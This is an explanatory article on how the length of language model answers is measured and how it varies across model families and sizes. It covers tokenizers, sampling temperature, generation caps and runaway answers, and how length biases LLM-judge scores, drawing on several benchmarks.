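# Response length across language model families, and how it distorts comparisons between them

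## What is a response length distribution, and how is length measured?

A large language model is a program that learns from very large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. An instruction-tuned model, such as an everyday chat assistant, has been further trained to answer requests. Developers usually release these models in families that share a name and a training approach and differ mainly in size or version, such as Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Claude. Models from different families often write answers of quite different lengths to the same question, and even a single model's answers to the same question often vary in length.

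A model's response length distribution shows how often its answers have each length, over a stated set of prompts and a stated number of answers per prompt. The prompts must be stated because the same model will have different distributions on trivia questions and programming tasks. Response length matters mostly because it affects many measures of quality and variety, so a model that merely writes more can look more able or more inventive than it is.

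### How an answer comes to an end

Models write in tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates how a model chooses the next token, using the opening "So long and thanks for" and a vocabulary cut down to four words. The model computes a score for each word and converts the scores into probabilities of 0.44 for "all", 0.33 for "the", 0.15 for "your" and 0.08 for "that". The software then draws one word at random with those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the step on the longer text.

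A real vocabulary also contains an end token, which marks the end of a text. When the draw lands on it, the answer is over. Nothing in this procedure fixes a length in advance. If $h_k$ is the probability of the end token at step $k$, the chance that an answer stops at exactly step $n$ is

$$(1-h_1)(1-h_2)\cdots(1-h_{n-1})\,h_n.$$

Each $h_k$ depends on the text generated so far. It is close to zero in the middle of a sentence and higher where an answer could reasonably finish. An answer that opens with "Here are seven reasons" is unlikely to stop before the seventh, while one that opens with "No" may stop after a sentence. Random sampling of the first few tokens can therefore change the length by hundreds of tokens.

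Sampling temperature is one of two settings that control how much chance affects the choice of each token. The software divides each possible next token's score by the temperature, then turns the results into probabilities. In Jurafsky and Martin's example with four words, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59, and 0.1 raises it to 0.95. A temperature of 10 gives all four words similar probabilities, between 0.23 and 0.27. Near zero, the model picks the most likely token every time, so the same prompt always produces the same text and its length distribution shrinks to a single value.

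*The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) introduced the other setting, top-p, under the name nucleus sampling. The software keeps the smallest set of the most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, discards the rest and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. With p at 0.75, the four-word example keeps only "all" and "the", with rescaled probabilities of 0.57 and 0.43. Both settings treat the end token like any other token, so top-p can exclude it when it is improbable.

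### Three kinds of variation

Response length can vary in three ways. One model's answers to the same prompt differ in length from sample to sample, its typical length differs from prompt to prompt, and different models given the same prompts differ in typical length. A data set can separate all three only if it has several models, many prompts and repeated answers to each prompt.

Perez-Ramirez, Kostic and Boman (2025), in *CASTILLO*, sampled ten answers to each prompt from each of 13 openly available instruction-tuned models under fixed settings. The models had between 1 and 70 billion parameters (the trained numbers inside the network), and the prompts came from seven public collections. No model consistently gave the longest or shortest answers. A model that was brief on one prompt could be wordy on the next, so differences in length between models depend partly on the choice of prompts.

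Pooling variation between answers to the same prompt with variation between prompts makes a model's response length look more erratic than it is. Suppose a model averages about 100 tokens on one prompt and 500 on another, and repeated answers to either prompt have a standard deviation of 20. If the answers are pooled in equal numbers, the standard deviation is about 201, even though the model writes nearly the same amount each time a prompt is repeated. The pooled variance is the average variance within prompts (here 400) plus the variance of the prompt averages (here 40,000). One answer per prompt is not enough to separate the two.

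### What one runaway answer does to an average

The mean is the total length of the answers divided by the number of answers. The median is the middle length when the lengths are sorted, and the 90th percentile is the length that 90% of the answers do not exceed. The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation divided by the mean, which allows the spread of a terse model to be compared with that of a wordy one.

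Ten hypothetical answers to one prompt are 180, 200, 210, 220, 230, 240, 250, 260, 280 and 310 tokens long. In a second version of the example, the last answer fails to stop and runs to 15,000 tokens.

| | Ten ordinary answers | Nine ordinary, one runaway |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 238 | 1,707 |
| Median | 235 | 235 |
| 90th percentile | 280 | 280 |
| Standard deviation | 37 | 4,431 |
| Coefficient of variation | 0.15 | 2.6 |

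No answer in the second column is anywhere near the mean of 1,707 tokens. That mean is the right figure for calculating per-token charges, but it is a poor guide to the length of a typical answer. Such cases can occur in practice. Perez-Ramirez and colleagues saw some models fall into repetitive loops or ramble until they had used up the available memory, a failure known as degeneration. Among ordinary answers, the average coefficient of variation within a prompt is much smaller than 2.6, and it ranged from 7% to 45% across their combinations of model and prompt collection. Ten answers are too few to estimate high percentiles, since the 99th percentile of ten lengths is little more than the longest one.

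### Tokens, words and characters

Token counts are the natural unit for cost and computing time, and the model's software reports them automatically. But they are a seriously flawed measure of how much text a reader gets, because developers build different tokenizers (the components that cut text into tokens), and the same sentence can have a different number of tokens in each.

In *How Long Is a Piece of String?*, Roberts, Han and Albanie (2026) ran ten tokenizers on eight types of text, including essays, technical papers, code and financial tables. The number of characters per token differed between the highest and lowest tokenizers by about 20–50% on most types, and by about 100% on emojis and long strings of digits. The word "antidisestablishmentarianism" takes four tokens in one tokenizer and nine in another. They also tested the rule of thumb that a token equals 0.75 words. For Claude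 and Gemini, the ratio was well above that on the 5,000 most frequent English words; for DeepSeek and Mistral it was closer to 0.6 on the 10,000 most frequent, and for words picked at random from a dictionary it fell to between 0.35 and 0.45. Converting tokens to words with one fixed factor therefore makes some families look wordier than others on identical text.

Comparing models within one family does not remove the problem. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, it warned that the model's new tokenizer could turn the same input into as much as 1.35 times as many tokens as before. Opus 4.7's token counts could therefore be about a third higher than Opus 4.6's for text of the same length.

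How much of this matters depends on the size of the gap in question. *OckBench* (2025), a benchmark of how many tokens models spend on reasoning problems, includes a direct check: its developers ran the complete outputs of one model through several mainstream tokenizers, and the totals differed by at most 10%. That is much less than the range Roberts and colleagues found, probably because the text was of one kind and the tokenizers were all widely used ones. On text like that, a tokenizer cannot explain why one model writes twice as much as another, though it could account for a gap of 8%. (OckBench counts the reasoning that many current models write out before the answer proper. Other counts leave it out, which is one more thing to settle before comparing two figures.)

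The type of text also changes the count under a single tokenizer, and by more. *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language* (2026) reports that documents range from 2.4 to 5.5 bytes per token, where a byte is roughly one character of plain English. A stretch of about 4,000 bytes came to 1,000 tokens in one book and 1,600 in another.

Word and character counts do not depend on a tokenizer, but word boundaries are unclear in program code and tables, and character counts include formatting marks unless these are stripped first. Languages also divide text into words differently. In *Cross-Lingual Response Consistency in Large Language Models*, Baluta (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the same 12 prompts in six languages, three times each, and the French answers averaged 266 words while the German ones averaged 205. Some of that gap may come from the model's behavior, but some surely comes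 from German compounds, which express in one word what French spreads over several.

The choice of unit can change which of two sets of answers is longer. In *Investigating the Influence of Prompt and Response Languages on LLM Content Generation*, Nguyen, Tieu and colleagues (2026) put 68 questions on ethics, culture, health and social life to five models, in English and in Norwegian. They measured every answer in words, characters and tokens, using the same reference tokenizer for all five models.

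| | English prompt, English answer | Norwegian prompt, Norwegian answer |
|---|---|---|
| Mean words | 428 | 345 |
| Mean tokens | 614 | 804 |
| Tokens per word | 1.4 | 2.3 |

The Norwegian answers have 20% fewer words and 31% more tokens. Norwegian joins words into compounds, which lowers the word count ("informasjonstetthet" is "information density"), and a tokenizer built mainly on English splits those compounds into many pieces, which raises the token count. Using a single reference tokenizer makes token counts comparable across models, but not across languages. The token count of 804 is the relevant number for a bill or a time limit. Word and character counts, preferably both, are better for judging whether Norwegian readers get less text.

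### When the true length is unknown

Another weakness of the 804 figure is that almost every experiment sets a generation cap, a maximum number of tokens after which the software cuts the answer off. If an answer reaches the cap, its recorded length is only a lower bound on how long the full answer would have been. Statisticians call this censoring. It also happens in medical trials that end while some patients are still alive, because those patients are known only to have survived longer than the trial lasted.

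Nguyen and colleagues capped answers at 1,000 tokens for most of their models and at 2,000 for Claude, and did not record why each answer stopped. They later found 110 answers that ended without closing punctuation, including 58 Norwegian answers to Norwegian prompts and 14 English answers to English prompts. The cap affected Norwegian answers most because they use the most tokens, so the true Norwegian mean is probably above 804, the gap in tokens wider than 31%, and the gap in words narrower than 20%. They say that only a rerun with a much higher cap would settle the question.

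Censoring can change the mean much more than the median. Capping the invented answers with the runaway at 1,000 tokens lowers their mean from 1,707 to 307 but leaves the median at 235. In a sample with runaways, the mean depends largely on the cap the experimenter chose. The median stays the same as long as fewer than half of the answers reach the cap. Perez-Ramirez and colleagues allowed 15,000 tokens, enough for nearly any answer that would end on its own, and flagged the prompts where at least one answer reached that limit.

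### Length on the path from model to score

Much of the evidence on how length affects scores comes from automatic grading. An LLM judge is a language model that scores answers, or picks the better of two, in place of a human rater. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) set out to correct AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 instructions with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. A model's win rate is the share of prompts on which the judge prefers its answer to a fixed baseline model's. AlpacaEval's judge gives a probability for each comparison, so the win rate is the average of those probabilities, and a model compared with itself scores 50%.

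Papers on the subject commonly call length a confounder of such scores. For example, the recent *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026) states that length "can confound preference-based evaluation". *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* calls length a confounder in its abstract and, a few lines later, also a mediator. In causal inference, these two terms mean different things and lead to different advice.

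A confounder affects both of the things being compared, while a mediator is a step through which one affects the other. Ho (2025), in *Regression adjustment for causal inference*, illustrates the difference with a survey of exercise and blood sugar in about 3,000 people. Those who exercised enough had blood sugar readings 2.7 units lower than those who didn't. But older people exercise less and also have higher blood sugar, so age is a confounder. Adjusting for age, sex and education shrinks the difference to about 1.7, and adjusting for obesity as well shrinks it to 1.5. If exercise lowers weight and lower weight lowers blood sugar, obesity is a mediator, and 1.5 understates the effect of exercise because it leaves out the part that comes through weight loss. If obesity instead keeps people from exercising, it is a confounder and 1.5 is the better estimate. The regression is the same in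 both cases, so choosing between the estimates requires knowing what causes what.

For language models the corresponding diagram is short:

- model → length of the answer → score
- model → everything else about the answer → score

The first arrow holds because models differ in how much they write. The second holds because judges tend to reward longer answers, as *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found for medical questions even after controlling for the question and the model that wrote the answer. Length is therefore a mediator. To be a confounder, it would have to affect the choice of model, which it can't do because that choice comes before the answer. Prompt difficulty would be a confounder if the two models had faced different sets of prompts, but giving both the same prompts removes that problem.

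The usual advice is to adjust for confounders, but not for mediators when estimating a total effect. A company choosing an assistant for its customers, and willing to use the judge as a proxy for them, wants the total effect of choosing one model over the other. Length is part of what the customers will get, so adjusting for it would remove part of that effect. A researcher who wants to know whether a new training method improved the substance of the answers, or only made them longer, needs what *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* calls the controlled direct effect, which is the effect that remains after removing any variation in the mediator. Dubois and colleagues aim to estimate this effect by asking what the win rate would be if both models' answers had the same length. They list the wish to compare models this way as a simplifying assumption.

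If one model covers three side effects of a drug and another covers only one, the first model's answer is longer and also better. Completeness causes both the length and the higher score, so a researcher who holds length fixed can remove some of the real improvement along with the padding. How much is lost depends on the method of adjustment.

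## How much do response lengths differ between model families and sizes?

CASTILLO, which Perez-Ramirez and colleagues published in May 2025, was to their knowledge the first public data set on how response lengths vary across models. It covers 13 models: four sizes of Llama (1, 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters), three of Qwen 2.5, two of Gemma 3, one small Phi-4 and three different Mistral models. The prompts come from three collections that are mostly general requests in plain language (Alpaca, Dolly and ShareGPT) and four collections of programming problems (Mbpp, Apps, DS-1000 and BigCodeBench). The data set uses up to 2,000 prompts from each collection and has about 130,000 prompt-model pairs, with ten answers for each pair.

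On some collections, mean lengths differ between models by several hundred tokens. ShareGPT and Apps drew especially long answers. Models also differ in how much their answers to the same prompt vary in length. The standard deviation of ten answers to a prompt averaged a few dozen tokens for the 4B Gemma on DS-1000 and a couple of hundred for Mistral's Mixtral 8x7B. Coefficients of variation reached 45%, at which a model that averages 600 tokens on a prompt will often return answers as short as 330 or as long as 870. A single answer from each of two models is therefore weak evidence about which writes more, even on that prompt.

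Most of the models write longer responses on the programming collections than on Alpaca or Dolly. The Gemma models do the opposite, so compared with the other families, they seem wordier on everyday requests than on code. Perez-Ramirez and colleagues attribute this to differences in tuning and architecture, but they did not test either explanation.

### Runaway answers in small models

In CASTILLO, size most clearly affects how often a model fails to stop. Perez-Ramirez and colleagues found 956 prompt-model pairs, less than 1% of the total, in which at least one of the ten answers degenerated in this way. The 1B Llama produced more than 40% of them. The 1B, 3B and 8B Llamas degenerated on every prompt collection, while Gemma 12B and Ministral 8B never degenerated. Within families, smaller models were generally more prone to it.

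For the 1B Llama, this works out at roughly one prompt in 25 to 30, which is enough to make its mean length misleading. Suppose a small model's ordinary answers average 400 tokens, but on 3.5% of prompts, one answer in ten reaches the 15,000-token cap. Only one answer in 286 overall reaches the cap, but the mean rises to 451. If half of the answers to those prompts reach the cap, the mean is 656. A large model with the same ordinary answers and none that reach the cap would average 400, so the small model would appear to write 13% more in the first case and 64% more in the second.

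Perez-Ramirez and colleagues seem to include every answer, even runaways, in the averages they plot for each model, so runaways may explain part of the gap they show between small and large models. The data set stores all ten lengths for each pair, so anyone can compute medians instead. It also comes in a cleaned version without the degenerate answers. That version is better for measuring typical length, but it omits the runaways that a user of the 1B Llama would certainly notice, so a fair description of a small model needs both a median and a rate of runaways.

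Phi-4-mini's answers to one Apps problem resemble the invented case in the previous section. The problem was to write a function that finds the word "Wally" in a string. Nine of the ten answers were between 353 and 636 tokens long, but the tenth repeated "Wally" over and over and reached 13,443 tokens. The mean length was 1,776 tokens and the median was 487.

The long answer ended before the cap, so catching it required an extra rule. Perez-Ramirez and colleagues also flag a pair if the standard deviation of its answer lengths is more than twice the mean and the longest answer has at least 8,500 tokens. This works well when a single answer runs away. But if a pair has two answers of 10,000 tokens and eight of 400, the standard deviation is only about 1.7 times the mean, and the rule misses the pair. The count of 956 is therefore probably too low, and the undercount is likely largest for the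 models whose answers run away most often.

The effect of size is also hard to separate from differences in version and design in this data. The 1B and 3B Llamas belong to release 3.2, the 8B to 3.1 and the 70B to 3.3. The 7B Qwen is a special edition for very long inputs, and the three Mistral models have different designs. The two Gemma models allow a cleaner comparison. The 4B model degenerated on some prompts and the 12B on none.

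### Holding temperature and unit fixed

Perez-Ramirez and colleagues ran each model at its own default settings, as they explain in their list of limitations. Elsewhere they describe the differences between models as arising "under identical generation settings", but the settings stayed the same only across a model's ten answers to a prompt and could differ between models. Temperature is one such setting, and it can affect length, as the next section explains. The lengths are also measured in tokens, and the families use different tokenizers. A gap between Gemma and Llama in CASTILLO therefore mixes the effects of training, temperature and tokenizer.

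Each model appears at only one temperature, so no statistical adjustment can separate the effect of training from that of temperature. The tokenizer problem is easier to address, because the data set keeps the full text of the shortest and longest answer for each pair. One could use those texts to estimate how many characters a token covers in each model's answers.

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), a later paper, held the settings fixed, using a temperature of 0.6 for 13 models, and counted words. It reports lengths only as averages over all the models, so families can't be ranked from it, but it does show how strongly the task affects length. The averages range from 120 words for summarizing news articles to 872 for WildBench, a collection of varied user requests. Within a single mathematics benchmark, answers averaged 441 words for geometry problems and 227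 for algebra problems. A gap of 100 words between two families would be about 11% of the average on WildBench and 73% on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems where answers average 137 words.

*Synthetic Consumer Insight Generation with Large Language Models* (France and Albinsson, 2026) tests six models from OpenAI, Google, xAI and Mistral on the same tasks at the same five temperatures. But the tasks, naming up to four associations with a city or finishing a sentence, leave little room for responses to differ in length.

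The YapBench benchmark is the closest thing to a fair comparison across many families. In *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026) sent the same 304 English prompts to 76 models, counting a model with reasoning on and off as two. They measured answers in characters, ignoring formatting marks, and set the temperature to 0 where the provider allowed it. Some models, including the GPT-5 family, ran at their default settings.

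Every prompt in YapBench needs only a short answer. The prompts are 60 nearly empty messages, such as "help" or a row of emojis, 126 factual questions and 118 requests for a single line of code. Borisov and colleagues wrote the shortest sufficient answer to each prompt and counted how many characters longer a model's answer was. For example, the freezing point of water in Celsius needs one character ("0"), so a 147-character answer has an excess of 146. A model's overall score is the average of its three median excesses, one for each kind of prompt. The table shows one large model from each of nine families, with reasoning off where the benchmark lists both modes.

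| Model | Nearly empty messages | Factual questions | One line of code | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 139 | 59 | 2 | 66 |
| GPT-5.2 | 190 | 50 | 21 | 87 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 218 | 51 | 23 | 97 |
| Grok 4 | 129 | 248 | 2 | 126 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 335 | 87 | 257 | 226 |
| Qwen3 235B | 138 | 137 | 518 | 264 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 139 | 232 | 658 | 343 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 235 | 303 | 741 | 426 |
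| Mistral Large | 405 | 371 | 557 | 444 |

Overall, DeepSeek V3.2's excess is about five times GPT-5.2's, at roughly 70 extra words compared with 15. Scores across all 76 entries range from 23 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, a 2023 model, to 1,427 for GLM-4.5, but half fall between about 140 and 355.

The ranking changes from column to column, as it did in CASTILLO. Of the nine models, Grok 4 is the tersest on nearly empty messages, ties for tersest on code, and is among the wordiest on factual questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which is not in the table, has the reverse pattern, with an excess of 43 characters on factual questions and 936 on code. Different tokenizers and default temperatures cannot fully explain these changes in ranking, because the counts are in characters and mostly at temperature 0.

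A family name without a version number is a poor guide to length. GLM-4.5 has the highest score in the benchmark, GLM-4.6 scores 931, and GLM-4.7 scores 66, the fourth lowest. That drop is far larger than the gap between any two rows of the table. GPT-4 Turbo's excess is about five times GPT-4's. Scores rise only slightly over time. Borisov and colleagues report a correlation of 0.21 between release date and score among 57 models, so release date accounts for about 4% of the variation.

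Size has no consistent effect on these scores either. The next table compares models of different sizes within the same family. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do not publish the sizes of their closed models, so the table orders those by the developers' product tiers.

| Family | Small | Middle | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 (Haiku, Sonnet, Opus) | 333 | 285 | 97 |
| GPT-5 (nano, mini, full) | 175 | 251 | 101 |
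| GPT-4.1 (nano, mini, full) | 105 | 76 | 168 |
| Gemini 2.5 (Flash-Lite, Flash, Pro) | 476 | 211 | 540 |
| Qwen3 (14B, 32B) | 558 | | 725 |
| gpt-oss (20B, 120B) | 200 | | 270 |
| Llama 3.1 8B and 3.3 70B | 316 | | 313 |

The largest model writes the least in the Claude and GPT-5 rows and the most in four of the others. Some of these gaps are within the margin of error, which is about 40 characters for the smaller gpt-oss and 70 for the larger. The two Llamas write responses of nearly the same length. They are the same 8B and 70B models as in CASTILLO, where the 8B degenerated on all seven collections. The two results are consistent because runaway responses have little effect on a median, so a smaller model can be more likely to produce them without its typical answer being longer.

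YapBench has no essay prompts, so it does not measure how long a model's essays are. A model that answers "Paris" and stops may still write very long ones. Borisov and colleagues plan to add tasks where detail is useful. They also did not grade the answers, reasoning that nearly any instruction-tuned model gets these questions right. As a result, a short wrong answer would score as well as a short correct one. They set the temperature to 0, so they did not measure how much a model's response length varies when the same prompt is repeated.

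### Counting reasoning apart from the answer

Borisov and colleagues exclude a model's reasoning, which users often cannot see, from the length whenever the provider reports it separately. They ran 14 models with reasoning both on and off, and for nine of them the overall score changed by less than 10 characters. The switch may have had no effect in a few of these pairs, such as Phi-4-reasoning-plus, which is specifically trained to reason. Among the other five, turning reasoning on cut DeepSeek V3.2's excess from 426 to 215 characters but raised Qwen-Plus's from 267 to 800. Longer reasoning therefore doesn't reliably mean a longer visible answer.

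A model's reasoning can be far longer than its answer. When given only the digit 1 as a prompt, Olmo 3.1 32B Think wrote several hundred words about what the user might want and whether to follow an example in its instructions, then gave an eight-word answer. Counting output tokens would therefore classify a very short visible reply as a long one.

On some problems, nearly all of the difference in length between families is in the reasoning tokens. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) tested GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on problems with yes-or-no answers, such as whether a string of zeros and ones has more ones than zeros (the majority problem). GPT-5.2 was close to perfect at every level of reasoning effort and fell to chance with reasoning off. Gemini used many more tokens than GPT-5.2 on the majority problem and was less accurate. The comparison was possible because OpenAI and Google report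 the number of reasoning tokens separately. The experiment left out Claude because Anthropic did not report that number at the time and its interface had no way to turn internal reasoning off.

Anthropic hides Claude Opus 4.7's reasoning by default but still charges for it, according to the newsletter SemiAnalysis. The billed output tokens therefore include both the visible text and the hidden reasoning. A researcher can calculate the number of hidden tokens by counting the tokens in the visible text with the tokenizer for that version of the model, then subtracting that count from the total.

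The order of models by total token count can also reverse when a task is set up differently. *Distilling Answer Set Programming Theories from Large Language Models* (2026) had models write logic programs that answer questions about pictures, using two well-known question sets, CLEVR and GQA. In one version, the model replied once; in the other, it worked as an agent, using tools over many steps for up to an hour. The table gives average output in thousands of tokens, including reasoning.

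| Model | CLEVR, one reply | CLEVR, agent | GQA, one reply | GQA, agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 18.5 | 27.1 | 7.4 | 34.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.9 | 40.2 | 2.1 | 119.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4.1 | 22.8 | 1.7 | 66.0 |

On GQA, GPT-5 wrote more than three times as much as Sonnet when each model replied once, but less than a third as much when they worked as agents on the same questions. The single-reply averages come from only three runs each, and the one-hour limit may have cut off some of the agents, but either problem is unlikely to explain such a large reversal. In these results, whether GPT-5 is wordy depends on how it is used.

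A very low token count can also be a sign of failure. The open model gpt-oss-120b averaged about 100 output tokens per agent session, while DeepSeek V4 Pro produced between 42,000 and 107,000. A hundred tokens is hardly enough to attempt the task, so gpt-oss-120b probably stopped almost immediately.

The input token counts for the single replies show roughly how much the tokenizers matter. On GQA, what was presumably the same prompt came to 41,589 tokens for GPT-5, 55,571 for Sonnet 4.6 and 64,357 for Opus 4.7. GPT-5's single replies on GQA had three and a half times as many tokens as Sonnet's, but if output text converts to tokens at the same rate as input, they were closer to five times as long.

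Figures for newer models come mainly from Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests models independently of their developers. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, both at maximum effort, tied for first place on its index of general ability. Astra used 27,000 output tokens per task and Fable 78,000. Versions within a family can differ just as much. On the firm's coding tests, Astra used a third as many tokens per task as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

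These totals measure something different from the length of CASTILLO's answers, which run to a few hundred tokens. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the index combines nine sets of tasks, and several of them have the model work as an agent, in one case for up to 500 steps. Most of the output on such tasks is reasoning, code and commands that no customer reads. On a separate test of office work, Astra took 24 steps per task and Fable took 60, so Fable's higher totals may come as much from taking more steps as from writing more in each one.

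Artificial Analysis's methodology shares some of CASTILLO's weaknesses. It runs reasoning models at a temperature of 0.6 unless the developer recommends another, lets each one write up to the maximum its developer sets, and uses the token counts that providers report. If Fable's tokenizer produced 55% more tokens than Astra's from the same text, as Opus 4.7's seems to have done compared with GPT-5's, the ratio between 78,000 and 27,000 tokens would shrink from 2.9 to about 1.9 after adjusting for that difference.

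Comparisons with a group median can also mislead when the group mixes models with and without reasoning. Artificial Analysis' *Gemma 4 26B A4B* page describes that model, with reasoning on, as "somewhat verbose" because it generated 114 million tokens on the index, against a median of 94.3 million for open models of similar size. That group also includes models without reasoning, which usually write far less, so the 21% excess does not show that Gemma 4 writes more than other reasoning models of its size.

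## What shape do the distributions have, and what does temperature change?

A fitted curve can show whether two models differ in their ordinary answers, in their longest ones or in both. In *Analyzing and Modeling LLM Response Lengths with Extreme Value Theory*, Jiao, Gao and colleagues (2025) fitted such curves to the word counts of 14,301 answers from GPT-4o, a chat model that OpenAI released in 2024. The questions came from HotpotQA and require combining facts from several Wikipedia passages. The researchers generated 6,945 of the answers at temperature 0 and 7,356 at 0.7. They also collected 200 answers each from Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B and 600 from DeepSeek-V3, all at 0.7.

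Of the four curves they tried, the generalized extreme value distribution fitted best. Statisticians mostly use it for maxima, such as the highest flood of each year. An answer's length isn't a maximum of anything, so here it is simply a flexible, lopsided curve. The share of answers with at most $x$ words is

$$F(x)=\exp\left\{-\left[1+\xi\,\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}\right]^{-1/\xi}\right\}.$$

The location $\mu$ lies near the most common length, and about 37% of answers are shorter than $\mu$. The scale $\sigma$ sets how widely the lengths spread. The shape $\xi$ controls the tail. If $\xi$ is positive, the curve has no upper limit and thins out slowly. If $\xi$ is negative, the curve stops at a maximum length of $\mu-\sigma/\xi$.

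For GPT-4o at a temperature of 0.7, the location is 26.2 words and the scale 14.2. The next-best fit was the log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the length follows a bell curve. Its root-mean-square error was more than twice as large (0.00112 against 0.00047). By the usual standards, it also did decisively worse on the Akaike information criterion (66,434 against 65,783), which penalizes extra parameters and is better when lower.

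### Are lengths bounded?

Jiao and colleagues report a shape parameter of −0.41 for GPT-4o and infer that response lengths have an upper bound of 60.8 words at a temperature of 0.7. But 5% of those answers were longer than 108.7 words, and the longest had 680.

The error is in the sign of the shape parameter. They fitted the curves with SciPy, a Python library for scientific computing. According to SciPy's *Generalized Extreme Value Distribution*, several other sources and packages use the opposite sign, and a negative value in SciPy means a curve with a lower limit and no upper one. GPT-4o's shape is therefore +0.41 in the formula above. The formula for the maximum gives the figure of 60.8 if the sign is wrong. With the right sign, the fitted 95th percentile is 109 words, almost exactly the same as in the data.

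Jiao and colleagues also fitted a separate curve, a generalized Pareto distribution, to the answers beyond the 95th percentile and found a shape of +0.36. The two values look contradictory in the paper but agree well once the sign is corrected. It remains uncertain how heavy the tail is, because starting the second curve at the 97th percentile instead lowers its shape to 0.18. With a shape of 0.41, doubling an already extreme length cuts the share of answers beyond it by a factor of about five. Real answers have an upper limit on length only because of the generation cap.

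### Different in the middle, alike in the tail

Solving the formula for $x$ gives the length that a share $q$ of the answers do not exceed:

$$x_q=\mu+\frac{\sigma}{\xi}\left[(-\ln q)^{-\xi}-1\right].$$

For GPT-4o's median, $q$ is 0.5 and $-\ln q$ is 0.693. The bracket divided by $\xi$ is about 0.40, so the median is 26.2 + 14.2 × 0.40, or roughly 32 words. The table gives the same calculation for all four models at a temperature of 0.7, using the usual sign convention for the shape parameter.

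| Model | Answers | Location | Scale | Shape | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 7,356 | 26.2 | 14.2 | 0.41 | 32 | 109 |
| Qwen3-8B | 200 | 40.4 | 24.2 | 0.40 | 50 | 178 |
| Qwen3-14B | 200 | 38.6 | 25.6 | 0.37 | 49 | 177 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 600 | 63.4 | 29.8 | 0.14 | 75 | 173 |

DeepSeek-V3's median answer is 49% longer than Qwen3-8B's. The mean length implied by the fits is only 22% higher, at about 85 words versus 70, and the two models' 95th percentiles are nearly the same.

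The samples are small for describing the tails, since only about ten of Qwen3-8B's answers were longer than its 95th percentile. On these curves, the standard error of a sample's 95th percentile is around 25 words for Qwen3-8B and 8 for DeepSeek-V3, so the true 95th percentiles could easily be tens of words apart. The medians have standard errors of only 2 or 3 words, so the difference between them is reliable.

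Jiao and colleagues also suggest that larger models vary less, because Qwen3-14B's shape parameter is slightly closer to zero than Qwen3-8B's. But the difference is 0.03, well within the margin of error of roughly 0.15 on each estimate with 200 answers per model.

### Ordinary answers barely respond to temperature

Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 moved GPT-4o's location from 25.60 to 26.19 words and its scale from 13.56 to 14.20, and left the shape unchanged. The implied median rose from 31.0 to 31.8 words, and the implied 95th percentile from 104 to 109. The changes in location and scale are each about twice their standard error, so the effect may be real, but it is tiny. The gap in location between GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 is 37 words, more than 60 times the shift in location from raising the temperature.

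Even a stock phrase in the prompt mattered more than temperature. When Jiao and colleagues began each question with "As previously stated," the location at temperature 0.7 fell to 24.80 and the scale to 12.46. The fits give little support for their abstract's association of higher temperature with heavier tails. With the added phrase, the shape went from 0.355 to 0.361 at the higher temperature, a change well within the error. Without the phrase, the longest answer was longer at temperature 0 (741 words against 680).

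At temperature 0 there is almost no randomness, so nearly all of the variation in length must come from differences between questions. Jiao and colleagues conclude instead that length depends mainly on the model's generation process, because the length of a question barely predicts the length of its answer (a correlation of −0.08). But two ten-word questions can need answers of very different lengths. If random sampling adds its own variance to the variance between questions, the increase in scale implies that sampling accounts for only about 9% of the total at temperature 0.7.

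Salari, Amamou and colleagues (2026), in *How Temperature Shapes Ideological Discourse in Retrieval-Augmented Generation?*, found that temperature had a similarly small effect on response length for questions about COVID-19 treatments. They tested GPT-4o-mini, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Gemini 2.0 and Qwen2.5 at five temperatures from 0.1 to 0.9. Without added documents, mean length stayed between 150.9 and 152.1 tokens. Adding relevant documents to the prompt lengthened responses by more than 100 tokens on average, and the mean then rose with temperature from 259.5 to 268.9 tokens, or less than 4%.

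A flat average is plausible because raising the temperature has two opposing effects on the end token. Suppose an answer has reached its natural end, and the end token has a probability of 0.95, with the other 0.05 spread evenly over 1,000 tokens. The probability of stopping is above 0.999 at a temperature of 0.7 but only 0.42 at 1.5, so at high temperatures the answer often continues past its natural end. In the middle of a sentence, where the end token is very improbable, a high temperature instead makes a premature stop more likely. Which effect is larger depends on the model, the prompt, and whether top-p removes the improbable tokens first.

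### One prompt, many answers

The lengths of repeated answers to the same prompt also have a long tail. In *Robust Length Prediction*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) collected 16 answers per prompt from Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B on mathematics, coding, long texts and chat. The typical gap between an answer's length and the median for its prompt ranged from 11.5% of the median (Qwen on mathematics) to 18.2% (Llama on long texts). In six prompts they chose as illustrations, the longest answer was two to four times the median length.

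*Scheduling LLM Inference with Uncertainty-Aware Output Length Predictions* (2026) reports a far larger spread, based on 100 answers by Llama-3-8B to each of 1,000 prompts from real chats. The 90th percentile for a prompt averaged 4.6 times its median, and the coefficient of variation averaged 1.09, compared with averages of at most 0.45 in CASTILLO. Wang and colleagues also tested Llama-3-8B on chat prompts, so the model cannot explain the disagreement, which probably comes from some difference in prompts or settings. The lower figures come from two independent data sets and are the safer guide to a typical prompt.

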